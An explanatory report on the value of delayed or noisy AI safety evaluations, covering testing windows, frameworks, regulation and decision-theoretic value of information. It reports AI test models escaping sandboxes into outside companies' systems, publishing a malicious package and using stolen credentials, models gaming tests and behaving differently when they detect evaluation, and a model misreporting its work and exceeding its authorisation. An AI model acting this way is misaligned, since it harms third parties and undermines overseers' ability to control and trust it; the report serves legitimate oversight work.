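# The Value of Delayed or Noisy AI Safety-Evaluation Results to Developers and Regulators

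## What are safety-evaluation results used for, and how can they fall short?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, meant to inform a decision about risk. It usually consists of a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the model's responses. Developers and regulators use the score mainly as evidence of whether releasing the model would help someone make a weapon or break into a company's network, or whether the model would do damage that nobody asked for.

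No test directly measures the real-world risk a model poses. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of biological weapons. Since evaluators don't stage an attack to see whether a model helps, they measure a proxy, such as whether the model gives accurate laboratory information or how much planning time it saves a volunteer. Someone then has to judge what the proxy implies about the real risk.

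### What evaluators test

OpenAI ran all three main kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives numbers for each.

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which requires a model to write working attack code for known software vulnerabilities. That score was hard to interpret because the answers might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

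A behaviour test looks at what a model does when it has a choice. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from the evaluation those models had been working on, planted decoy targets around them, and counted how often a model went after a decoy instead of solving its task. One model, Sol, did so in 56% of tests, and another, Astra, in none. Both ran without their production safeguards, so 56% is not the rate to expect from Sol in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests like this one with monitoring during training and deployment, and with adversarial audits that look for failures.

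A safeguards test checks whether the protections around a model hold. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of the requests for forbidden hacking help and Sol refused 59%. Refusal is the first layer of protection. OpenAI also runs classifiers that screen for abuse and reviews past activity, and these layers need their own tests.

A high score on the jailbreak test supports releasing a model, whereas a high score on a capability test such as ExploitBench counts against it.

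### Who runs the tests and who acts on them

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Outside evaluators do some of it, including the nonprofits METR, which studies what models can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests them on biology. The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an interviewee in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Developers largely set the terms of outsiders' work. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to carry out assessments inside the company. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but noted that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

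Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from the major companies before and after release. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI described an independent evaluation as a snapshot and said the science of evaluation was too new for anyone to certify a system as safe.

The developer usually makes the release decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and a separate trust. Regulators have mostly followed the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces parts of the frontier-AI laws in California,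 New York and the European Union back to voluntary frameworks of this kind. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of one OpenAI decision to hold back a model but objected to a private company making it.

The choice is wider than release or no release. On the strength of a result, a developer can:

- release the model;
- release it with added safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, when it put automatic monitoring for misbehaviour on all use of the model with tools, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026);
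- restrict it to certain users, as Anthropic did when it offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, an example from ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*;
- use it inside the company only, which OpenAI now treats as a separate stage between research and public release, with a safety review before each step, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains;
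- hold it, meaning not release it for the time being;
- withdraw it from users who already have it, which no longer works once people have downloaded the model itself.

The clearest recent example of a developer holding back a model because of test results is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI dropped its planned release in late September 2026 because the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users accurately what work it had done. The head of safety systems said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that there was a trade-off, since the model was also less inclined than earlier ones to give up on a task when it met an obstacle. Holding it back therefore meant forgoing that improvement.

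### How a framework ties a result to an action

Developers publish safety frameworks that link evaluation scores to decisions, since a score alone does not determine what to do. These frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie deployment, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds that evaluations inform. The frameworks differ in what they cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted eight developers with stated conditions for halting their development plans, nine that address how often to evaluate, and seven that address elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability during a test.

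OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help would be Critical.

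Before each covered release, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset score levels that indicate a threshold may have been reached. The results are reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and deeper testing. A High finding requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards in place before release. A Critical finding also requires them during development, so it can stop internal work on an unreleased model.

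Astra strained this procedure in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for a firmer result, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, in response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra results. The firm finding that Astra was Critical came on 1 September, and the release followed two days later. OpenAI therefore took most of the disruptive measures on the basis of a preliminary result. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging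 Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by 18 August because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it drafted them.

Anthropic has loosened the link between evaluation results and its response to them. In its first policy, in 2023, it promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful could set the pace. It also concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong overall argument that the risk is contained. This leaves room for judgement when a test turns out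 to be poor, but makes it harder for outsiders to predict what a given result will lead to.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also bases its rules on capability levels. The company deals with doubtful measurements partly by applying early-warning evaluations and protections before a model reaches the level in question (Google DeepMind, 2025).

### Four ways a result can fall short

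Noise is random error, and it shrinks as evaluators make more test runs. OpenAI's rebuilt hacking benchmark has only 20 items. A model that could solve half of all such problems would score between 30% and 70% on a random draw of 20 about 95% of the time. Human testers also add noise. CSET cites a study of planning for biological attacks in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely than access to a language model to affect their success.

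Bias is systematic error, so running the same test more times does not remove it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. The test measured whether a model working as a coding agent would respect warnings. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models often noticed the test and guessed at its purpose. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. The match between test and real use was only approximate, and six models is a small sample, but a developer who took the test scores at face value would have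 thought its models less safe than they were.

Bias can also make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI treats the abilities found in any one attempt to elicit them as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

Partial coverage means the test leaves out some of the risk. NPR reported that SecureBio had agreed to five business days for its biology assessment of Astra, cut back the scope, and in the end received four. However accurate its findings were, they did not cover the parts it dropped. Such gaps matter because AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area does not mean the model would score low in the others.

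A result is late if it arrives after the decision it was meant to inform, or after the model or its use has changed. AISI's most thorough assessments can take several weeks, but a Palisade Research staff member told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. An assessment of that depth, even if started on the day of the notice, could produce correct and complete results after the model was already in public use.

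Evaluators can often trade delay against noise, and in practice they have to. AISI first runs broad, low-accuracy automated tests that take a few days, and human experts follow up with slower work only where those tests find something worrying. If the tests miss a problem, the experts may never investigate it.

### Misses and false alarms

An evaluation error, whatever its cause, matters to a release decision when it puts the model on the wrong side of the pass threshold. A miss occurs when a dangerous model passes the test, and a false alarm occurs when a safe model fails it. A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it catches, so high sensitivity means few misses. Its specificity is the share of safe models it passes, so high specificity means few false alarms.

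OpenAI says it wants evaluations with high precision and high recall (sensitivity). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Unlike specificity, it depends on how common dangerous models are. If they are rare, even a test that passes nearly every safe model can produce more false alarms than true ones.

A developer can usually make a given test more sensitive but less specific by moving the pass mark. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026, when it acted because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, rather than waiting for proof that it had. Such a rule catches more dangerous models but also delays more safe ones.

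The four shortfalls affect these errors differently. Noise causes both kinds, mostly for models near the threshold. Bias increases one kind and reduces the other: a test like the one Hsu and Arnesen studied tends towards false alarms, and weak elicitation tends towards misses. Partial coverage adds misses, since a model can be dangerous in a way that nobody tested for. Lateness need not change either error rate, but a correct alarm after release cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

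A miss can expose the public to serious harm. A false alarm deprives people of a useful model, including defenders who would have used it to find and fix security flaws. Developers and regulators have to make decisions using results with some mix of these faults, or without any results. How much worse are decisions based on such results than those based on complete, timely ones, and how much better are they than decisions made with no results?

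## How long do evaluators get, and when do results appear?

Outside evaluators now usually get between three working days and three weeks with a new model before its release, judging by the cases that companies or evaluators have disclosed. Their results reach the public on release day, weeks later, or never.

Testing used to take longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it launched the model. By April 2025 OpenAI's testers had days, sometimes less than a week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One tester called this reckless, and OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests on near-final models.

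### Disclosed testing windows

Michael Chen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, searched evaluators' reports and system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results, for every stated length of access. Chen did the research with an AI model and spot-checked the output, so individual entries could be wrong. Two entries match fuller accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) also gives eight days for Claude Opus 4.5, and METR also gives two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The figures in the table below come from Chen's list, except those in the last row, which come from NPR's report on SecureBio.

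| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Disclosed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | under 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
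| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 working days |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini come from OpenAI and METR respectively, and they agree if OpenAI counted working days.

These cases may not be typical, because Chen had to leave out the many models that outsiders tested for an unstated time. That could skew the list either way, since developers have a reason to publicise generous testing windows and evaluators have a reason to mention short ones when explaining thin findings. Gaps in reporting have continued since Chen's list came out in June 2026. In a report that month on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed the model versions and documents OpenAI had provided, but not how long it had them.

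Evaluators may also get no time before release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, according to a Financial Times story covered in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access, and Anthropic gave no public explanation. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the same month, so this may have been a one-off decision rather than a new policy. Either way, each company decides what access to give AISI.

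### The 20-day standard

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Chen also quotes AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, under which 20 business days are often necessary for a substantially novel system. Both wordings allow exceptions, and a small update to a familiar model may well need less time.

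Most of the windows in the table are far shorter than the 20-day standard. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, and SecureBio had four with Astra. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, included only six weekdays.

GPT-5 comes closest. METR received its first checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 20 weekdays later. But METR's evaluation took only three of those four weeks, and it is unclear whether METR kept its access until release day. The extra time seems to have helped. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that more access and better evaluation science had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with earlier models.

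Frequent releases make it harder to fit in a longer testing window. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so 20 business days of outside testing would have taken up four of those weeks. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi argued that the few days outsiders had with the model were not enough, though he guessed that proper testing would probably have shown it was fit for release.

Developers' own staff have more time to test a model than outsiders do. Anthropic tested many versions of Opus 4.5 during training, and for each automated test of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks it reported the highest score that any version achieved. Its slowest biology tests would have taken too long on the final version, so it ran them on an earlier one. These tests included attacks by expert testers, as well as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task.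 Anthropic then compared the two versions on quicker automated tests and concluded that they performed equally well. This approach provides slow test results in time for the decision, as long as the quick tests would reveal any difference between the versions that matters.

### Days of access and days of testing

An evaluator with two weeks of access doesn't get two weeks of usable testing. METR published a dated account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which makes it possible to see where the time went:

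- On 4 November 2025 METR got access to an early checkpoint.
- On 5 November it sent OpenAI a list of questions about how the company had trained the model and what it knew of the model's abilities. OpenAI answered the most critical ones on 10 November.
- On 7 November METR got a second checkpoint, which OpenAI confirmed as the final one on 11 November.
- On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
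- On 14 November METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR had ten days between first access and its preliminary report. It collected nearly all the results in its published report after the bug warning, so it had only about two of those days to gather results it could trust. It had five more days before it published the final version on 19 November.

Checking the results also takes time. METR's main measure was the model's time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 test runs as possible cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. METR staff read the flagged runs and judged 14 to be real cheating. Counting those as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. If METR had reported before this review, its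 estimate would have been more than a third too high.

Other windows also contained less testing than their length suggests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a week with Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of attacks by testers. Apollo Research got its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release, but had fewer than twelve days to test it and declined to give a formal assessment.

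Evaluators often test a version that is never released to the public. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.5. AISI found no sabotage of safety research, but warned that it had tried only a limited set of scenarios. According to Anthropic, the released model refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the snapshot and remarked somewhat more often that it was being tested. Anthropic saw no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour and expected AISI's finding to hold. That is reassuring, but it is the developer's own judgement, and AISI did not test the released model.

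### When results appear

Developers usually see an outside evaluator's results before anyone else. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the release, and published its report on release day. The findings could have influenced OpenAI's release decision, but anyone relying on the public report got it too late to act before launch.

Some reports come out much later. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists publication dates of 7 August 2024 for its GPT-4o report, 86 days after launch, and 4 April 2025 for its Claude 3.7 report, at least five weeks after launch. METR also tests some models without the developer's involvement, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and does so after release.

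Opus 4.6 is a more recent example. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable. These reports set out the evidence on whether a model might covertly undermine the people using it. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed a version of the risk report dated 11 February and a revised one it received on 3 March. It published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release.

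The developer can also influence whether a result is published. METR tested Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve each report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

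The available counts of late or missing results span many models but cover only part of the field. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. In its data, 1,302 instances of developers' own reporting (87%) dated from a model's release and 191 (13%) came later. Some came much later, such as OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, which appeared a year and a half after release. The late reports tended to be more thorough than those published at release.

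The 13% probably understates how often results are late. The figure of 1,302 equals the study's 186 release reports multiplied by its seven subjects, so it seems to include every case in which a developer released a model and reported nothing on a subject. Excluding those cases would raise the late share, but the paper does not give the number needed to calculate by how much. The study also left out areas such as biosecurity, so it is only indirect evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities.

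Chinese developers rarely publish safety results at any stage. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the 31 had a result available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the models.

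The companies may have run private tests. The count also averages about 95 releases per company, so it probably includes many minor models that few people would expect to be tested at length. But SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results covering hacking, biology and loss of control. It gave no equivalent count for American companies, some of which publish system cards with their major launches.

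### What regulators receive, and when

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws also require developers to publish their safety frameworks. The reporting deadlines start only once something has gone wrong. They can help a regulator learn quickly about a danger that testing missed, but they don't give evaluators more time before a release.

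The European Commission has broader powers. TNW reported in August 2026 that, since the 2nd of that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Getting access to a model can still be slow. TNW reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks with Anthropic. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

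No US federal law requires approval before release, but the government has intervened in particular cases. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That month the administration also imposed temporary export restrictions that cut off foreign users of both models, and lifted those on Fable 5 in July.

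*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress that would make federal involvement routine. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers wait for the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could start work well before launch. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of them.

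## How is the value of an evaluation result calculated?

The value of a longer or better evaluation depends on how much its result would improve the release decision. The standard way to calculate this comes from statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. The value of information is the expected payoff from choosing after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff from choosing without it. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) worked out the formulas in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* for business problems that have the same structure as a release decision, such as whether to accept a batch of parts when an unknown share is defective.

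### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer has a new model and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. The developer can release the model or hold it, with these payoffs:

| | Model is safe (90%) | Model is dangerous (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −200 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative. They can be in any unit, such as millions of dollars, as long as twice as much is twice as good or twice as bad, so that averages make sense. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that patients cured or hours of research can serve as well as money.

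Without a test, releasing the model has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. Holding it has a payoff of 0, so the developer should hold it.

If the chance of danger is q, releasing the model has an expected payoff of 10 × (1 − q) − 200 × q, which is positive only when q is below 10/210, or about 4.8%. In general, the breakeven chance is the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the harm. An evaluation can justify releasing this model only if it lowers the estimated chance of danger from 10% to below 4.8%.

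### A result that is never wrong

Perfect information would let the developer release the model whenever it is safe and hold it whenever it is dangerous. The expected payoff would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Without information it is 0, so the value of perfect information is 9. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's terms, with a for the action, s for the true state of the model and u(a, s) for the payoff, the formula is:

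Value of perfect information = E[max u(a, s)] − max E[u(a, s)]

E is the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and max means choosing the best action. In the first term, the developer learns the state and then picks the best action for it. In the second, it must use the same action in every state.

The entire value of 9 comes from the case in which the model is safe. The cautious developer would have held the model without the evaluation, so learning that it is dangerous gains nothing. Learning that it is safe lets the developer release it, which gains 10, and the model is safe 90% of the time. For a developer that would otherwise have released the model, the value would come from the harm avoided.

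No real test of the same question can be worth more than 9, so a developer or regulator can reject an evaluation that costs more than that without knowing how accurate it is.

### A result that is sometimes wrong

Test A has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous:

- 810 safe models and 20 dangerous ones pass, so the chance of danger after a pass is 20/830, or 2.4%.
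- 90 safe models and 80 dangerous ones fail, so the chance of danger after a fail is 80/170, or 47%.

A pass brings the chance of danger below 4.8%, so the developer should release after a pass and hold after a fail. The 810 safe releases gain 8,100 and the 20 dangerous ones lose 4,000, which leaves 4,100 over 1,000 models, or 4.1 per model. The developer would get 0 without the test, so Test A is worth 4.1 per model.

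Raiffa and Schlaifer call this the value of sample information. With z for the test result, the formula is:

Value of sample information = E[max E(u(a, s) | z)] − max E[u(a, s)]

For each result the test might give, the developer works out the expected payoff of each action and picks the best one, then averages the payoffs of those best actions over all the possible results. A developer or regulator can therefore do the calculation before anyone runs the test, when deciding whether to order it.

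For a pass/fail test and a developer that would otherwise hold, the formula reduces to:

(chance safe × specificity × benefit) − (chance dangerous × miss rate × harm)

The miss rate is 1 minus the sensitivity. If the answer is negative, the developer ignores the test and its value is 0. For a developer that would otherwise release, the value is the harm that correct alarms prevent minus the benefit that false alarms forgo:

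(chance dangerous × sensitivity × harm) − (chance safe × false-alarm rate × benefit)

Test A is worth 4.9 less than perfect information. Misses account for 4.0 of that gap and false alarms for 0.9, even though there are only 20 misses per 1,000 models, compared with 90 false alarms. Raising the sensitivity by one percentage point adds 0.2 to the value of the test, while raising the specificity by one point adds 0.09. A developer with these payoffs should therefore prefer to spend on raising sensitivity, unless a point of sensitivity costs more than about twice as much as a point of specificity.

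### Results that cannot change the decision

Test B has the same 90% specificity but a sensitivity of only 50%. Of 1,000 models, 810 safe ones and 50 dangerous ones pass, so the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 50/860, or 5.8%. That is lower than the original 10% but above the 4.8% threshold, so the developer should hold whether the model passes or fails. Test B is worth nothing because the developer would have held without it.

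Evidence has value here only if some possible result would lead to a different action. Test B does not meet this condition, even though it catches half of all dangerous models and a pass cuts the chance of danger by more than 40%. With specificity at 90%, a test has value only if its sensitivity exceeds 59.5%, and raising sensitivity up to that point does not change the payoff.

A test can have value even when its result leaves the decision unchanged. Half of Test A's possible results leave it unchanged, because the developer holds after a fail just as it would have without the test. The test still has value because it might have produced a pass, which would have changed the decision. Likewise, even if Zvi guesses correctly that fuller testing would have shown Claude Opus 4.6 to be fit for release, that testing would have been worthless only if Anthropic would have released the model whatever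 the testers found.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove a version of this for a company that evaluates an AI agent already in use. If the company cannot make repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, the gross value of evaluation is zero and its net value is minus its cost. They conclude that a company cannot judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget. The same reasoning applies to a developer that has committed to a launch date, or to a regulator that cannot stop a release.

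Whether a result can change the decision also depends on what else the decision-maker knows. Suppose the developer runs Test A and then Test B, and their errors are independent. After a pass on Test A, the developer would release the model, but a fail on Test B would raise the chance of danger back up to 11%. Releasing only models that pass both tests increases the developer's expected payoff from 4.1 to 5.29, so Test B is worth 1.19 after Test A, even though it is worth nothing on its own.

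The value of a result also depends on the available actions. Suppose the developer could also release the model with restrictions, for a payoff of +4 if it is safe and −20 if it is dangerous. Restricted release is now the best choice without a test, with an expected payoff of 1.6. The developer would switch to holding the model if it failed Test B, so Test B is now worth 0.64. But the value of Test A drops from 4.1 to 2.5, because the developer now has a better option without the test. Zhang and Esposito similarly find that extra repair capacity can make an evaluation more or less valuable.

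### When is one test better than another?

Test A is better than Test B in the example, and it would be at least as good for any other decision about the same question, because adding random errors to Test A's results can make them equivalent to Test B's. Randomly changing about 39% of Test A's fails to passes and 4% of its passes to fails would give it Test B's error rates. Anyone with Test A's result could add these errors if doing so helped, so Test B's result can't be more useful.

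Under one half of Blackwell's theorem, named after the statistician David Blackwell, adding noise to a result never makes it more valuable to any single decision-maker, whatever their payoffs and prior beliefs. The other half is the converse. If one test is at least as valuable as another in every possible decision, the second must be equivalent to a noisy copy of the first. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for questions with two possible answers, such as safe or dangerous. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, noted that the comparison in this case depends only on the two kinds of error, which here are misses and false alarms.

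The theorem covers one decision-maker acting alone. When other people react to a result, as competitors or attackers might, a more accurate result can leave someone worse off.

The way evaluators report a result can also add noise. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has an example that is easy to adapt to safety testing. A safe model gets a clear pass 60% of the time, an unclear result 30% of the time and a clear fail 10% of the time. For a dangerous model, the pass and fail rates are swapped. If the evaluator has to report either a pass or a fail, and flips a coin when the result is unclear, sensitivity and specificity both become 75%. With the payoffs used here, the three-way report is worth 3.4, because the developer can release after clear passes and hold otherwise. The two-way report takes the same work to produce but is worth only 1.75,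 about half as much, because it hides which results were unclear.

Blackwell's theorem ranks only some pairs of tests. Test C has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, so it misses fewer dangerous models than Test A but raises many more false alarms. The theorem doesn't rank these two tests because neither is a noisy copy of the other. To match Test C's sensitivity, an evaluator using Test A would have to fail, at random, three quarters of the models that pass it, which would cut its specificity to 22.5%. To match Test A's specificity, an evaluator using Test C would have to ignore, at random, three quarters of its alarms, which would cut its sensitivity to about 24%.

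Which test is better then depends on the payoffs:

| | Test A | Test C |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity | 90% | 60% |
| Share of models classified correctly | 89% | 63.5% |
| Value if a dangerous release costs 100 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Value if a dangerous release costs 200 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Value if a dangerous release costs 400 | 0.1 | 3.4 |

Test C is wrong more than a third of the time, but it is still the better test once the loss from a dangerous release exceeds 180. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because it weights misses and false alarms equally. A test that passed every model would be worth nothing, even though it would be right 90% of the time, more often than Test A.

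Research on forecasting has reached similar conclusions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that when neither of two information sources dominates the other in Blackwell's sense, no ranking of them holds in every context. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains half the time. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that it rains as often as predicted, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A forecaster whose probabilities are slightly wrong but who can nearly always tell wet days from dry ones is more useful.

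Feng and colleagues also propose a measure for someone who has to choose between predictors without knowing how other people will use them. It is the largest advantage that one predictor has over the other in any decision, once all decisions are on the same scale. An institute that publishes results for many companies and agencies is in a similar position. It can avoid part of the problem by publishing its estimates of both error rates, because each reader can then calculate the result's value with their own payoffs, which a single accuracy score does not allow.

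### What testing costs

A test is worth running only if its value exceeds its cost. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the difference the net gain of sampling. In the example, Test A is worth running if it costs less than 4.1, and Test B on its own is not worth running at any price. They also derive a limit on further spending. After Test A, the developer's expected payoff is still 4.9 below what it would be with perfect information, so it should spend at most another 4.9 on testing.

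The most obvious cost of an evaluation is money for staff, computing and outside experts. Zhang and Esposito model this as a fixed cost for each round of evaluation plus a cost for each item tested, which makes very small rounds poor value.

Delay also lowers a test's value, by an amount that depends on what the developer would do without the test. A developer that would otherwise hold the model back loses nothing by waiting, although a slow test postpones the 4.1 it hopes to gain. A developer that would otherwise release the model loses the benefits of having it in use for as long as the test takes.

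Tests can also do harm. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) defines an evaluation's usefulness as the information gained minus ethical harm and material cost. One of its examples is Tesla's testing of self-driving cars on public roads in California, which drew criticism after crashes. The paper stresses that all three quantities are forecasts, because a team has to choose an evaluation before knowing what it will reveal or damage.

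In 2026 this kind of harm became a practical concern for AI developers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

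In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site most Python software comes from. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in AISI's own testing of Mythos 5, which AISI had deliberately connected to the internet.

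Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so the expected harm from any single run was small. But developers do many thousands of runs, and the damage can spread well beyond the test. The harm was also hard to predict. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and explained away signs that the systems were real.

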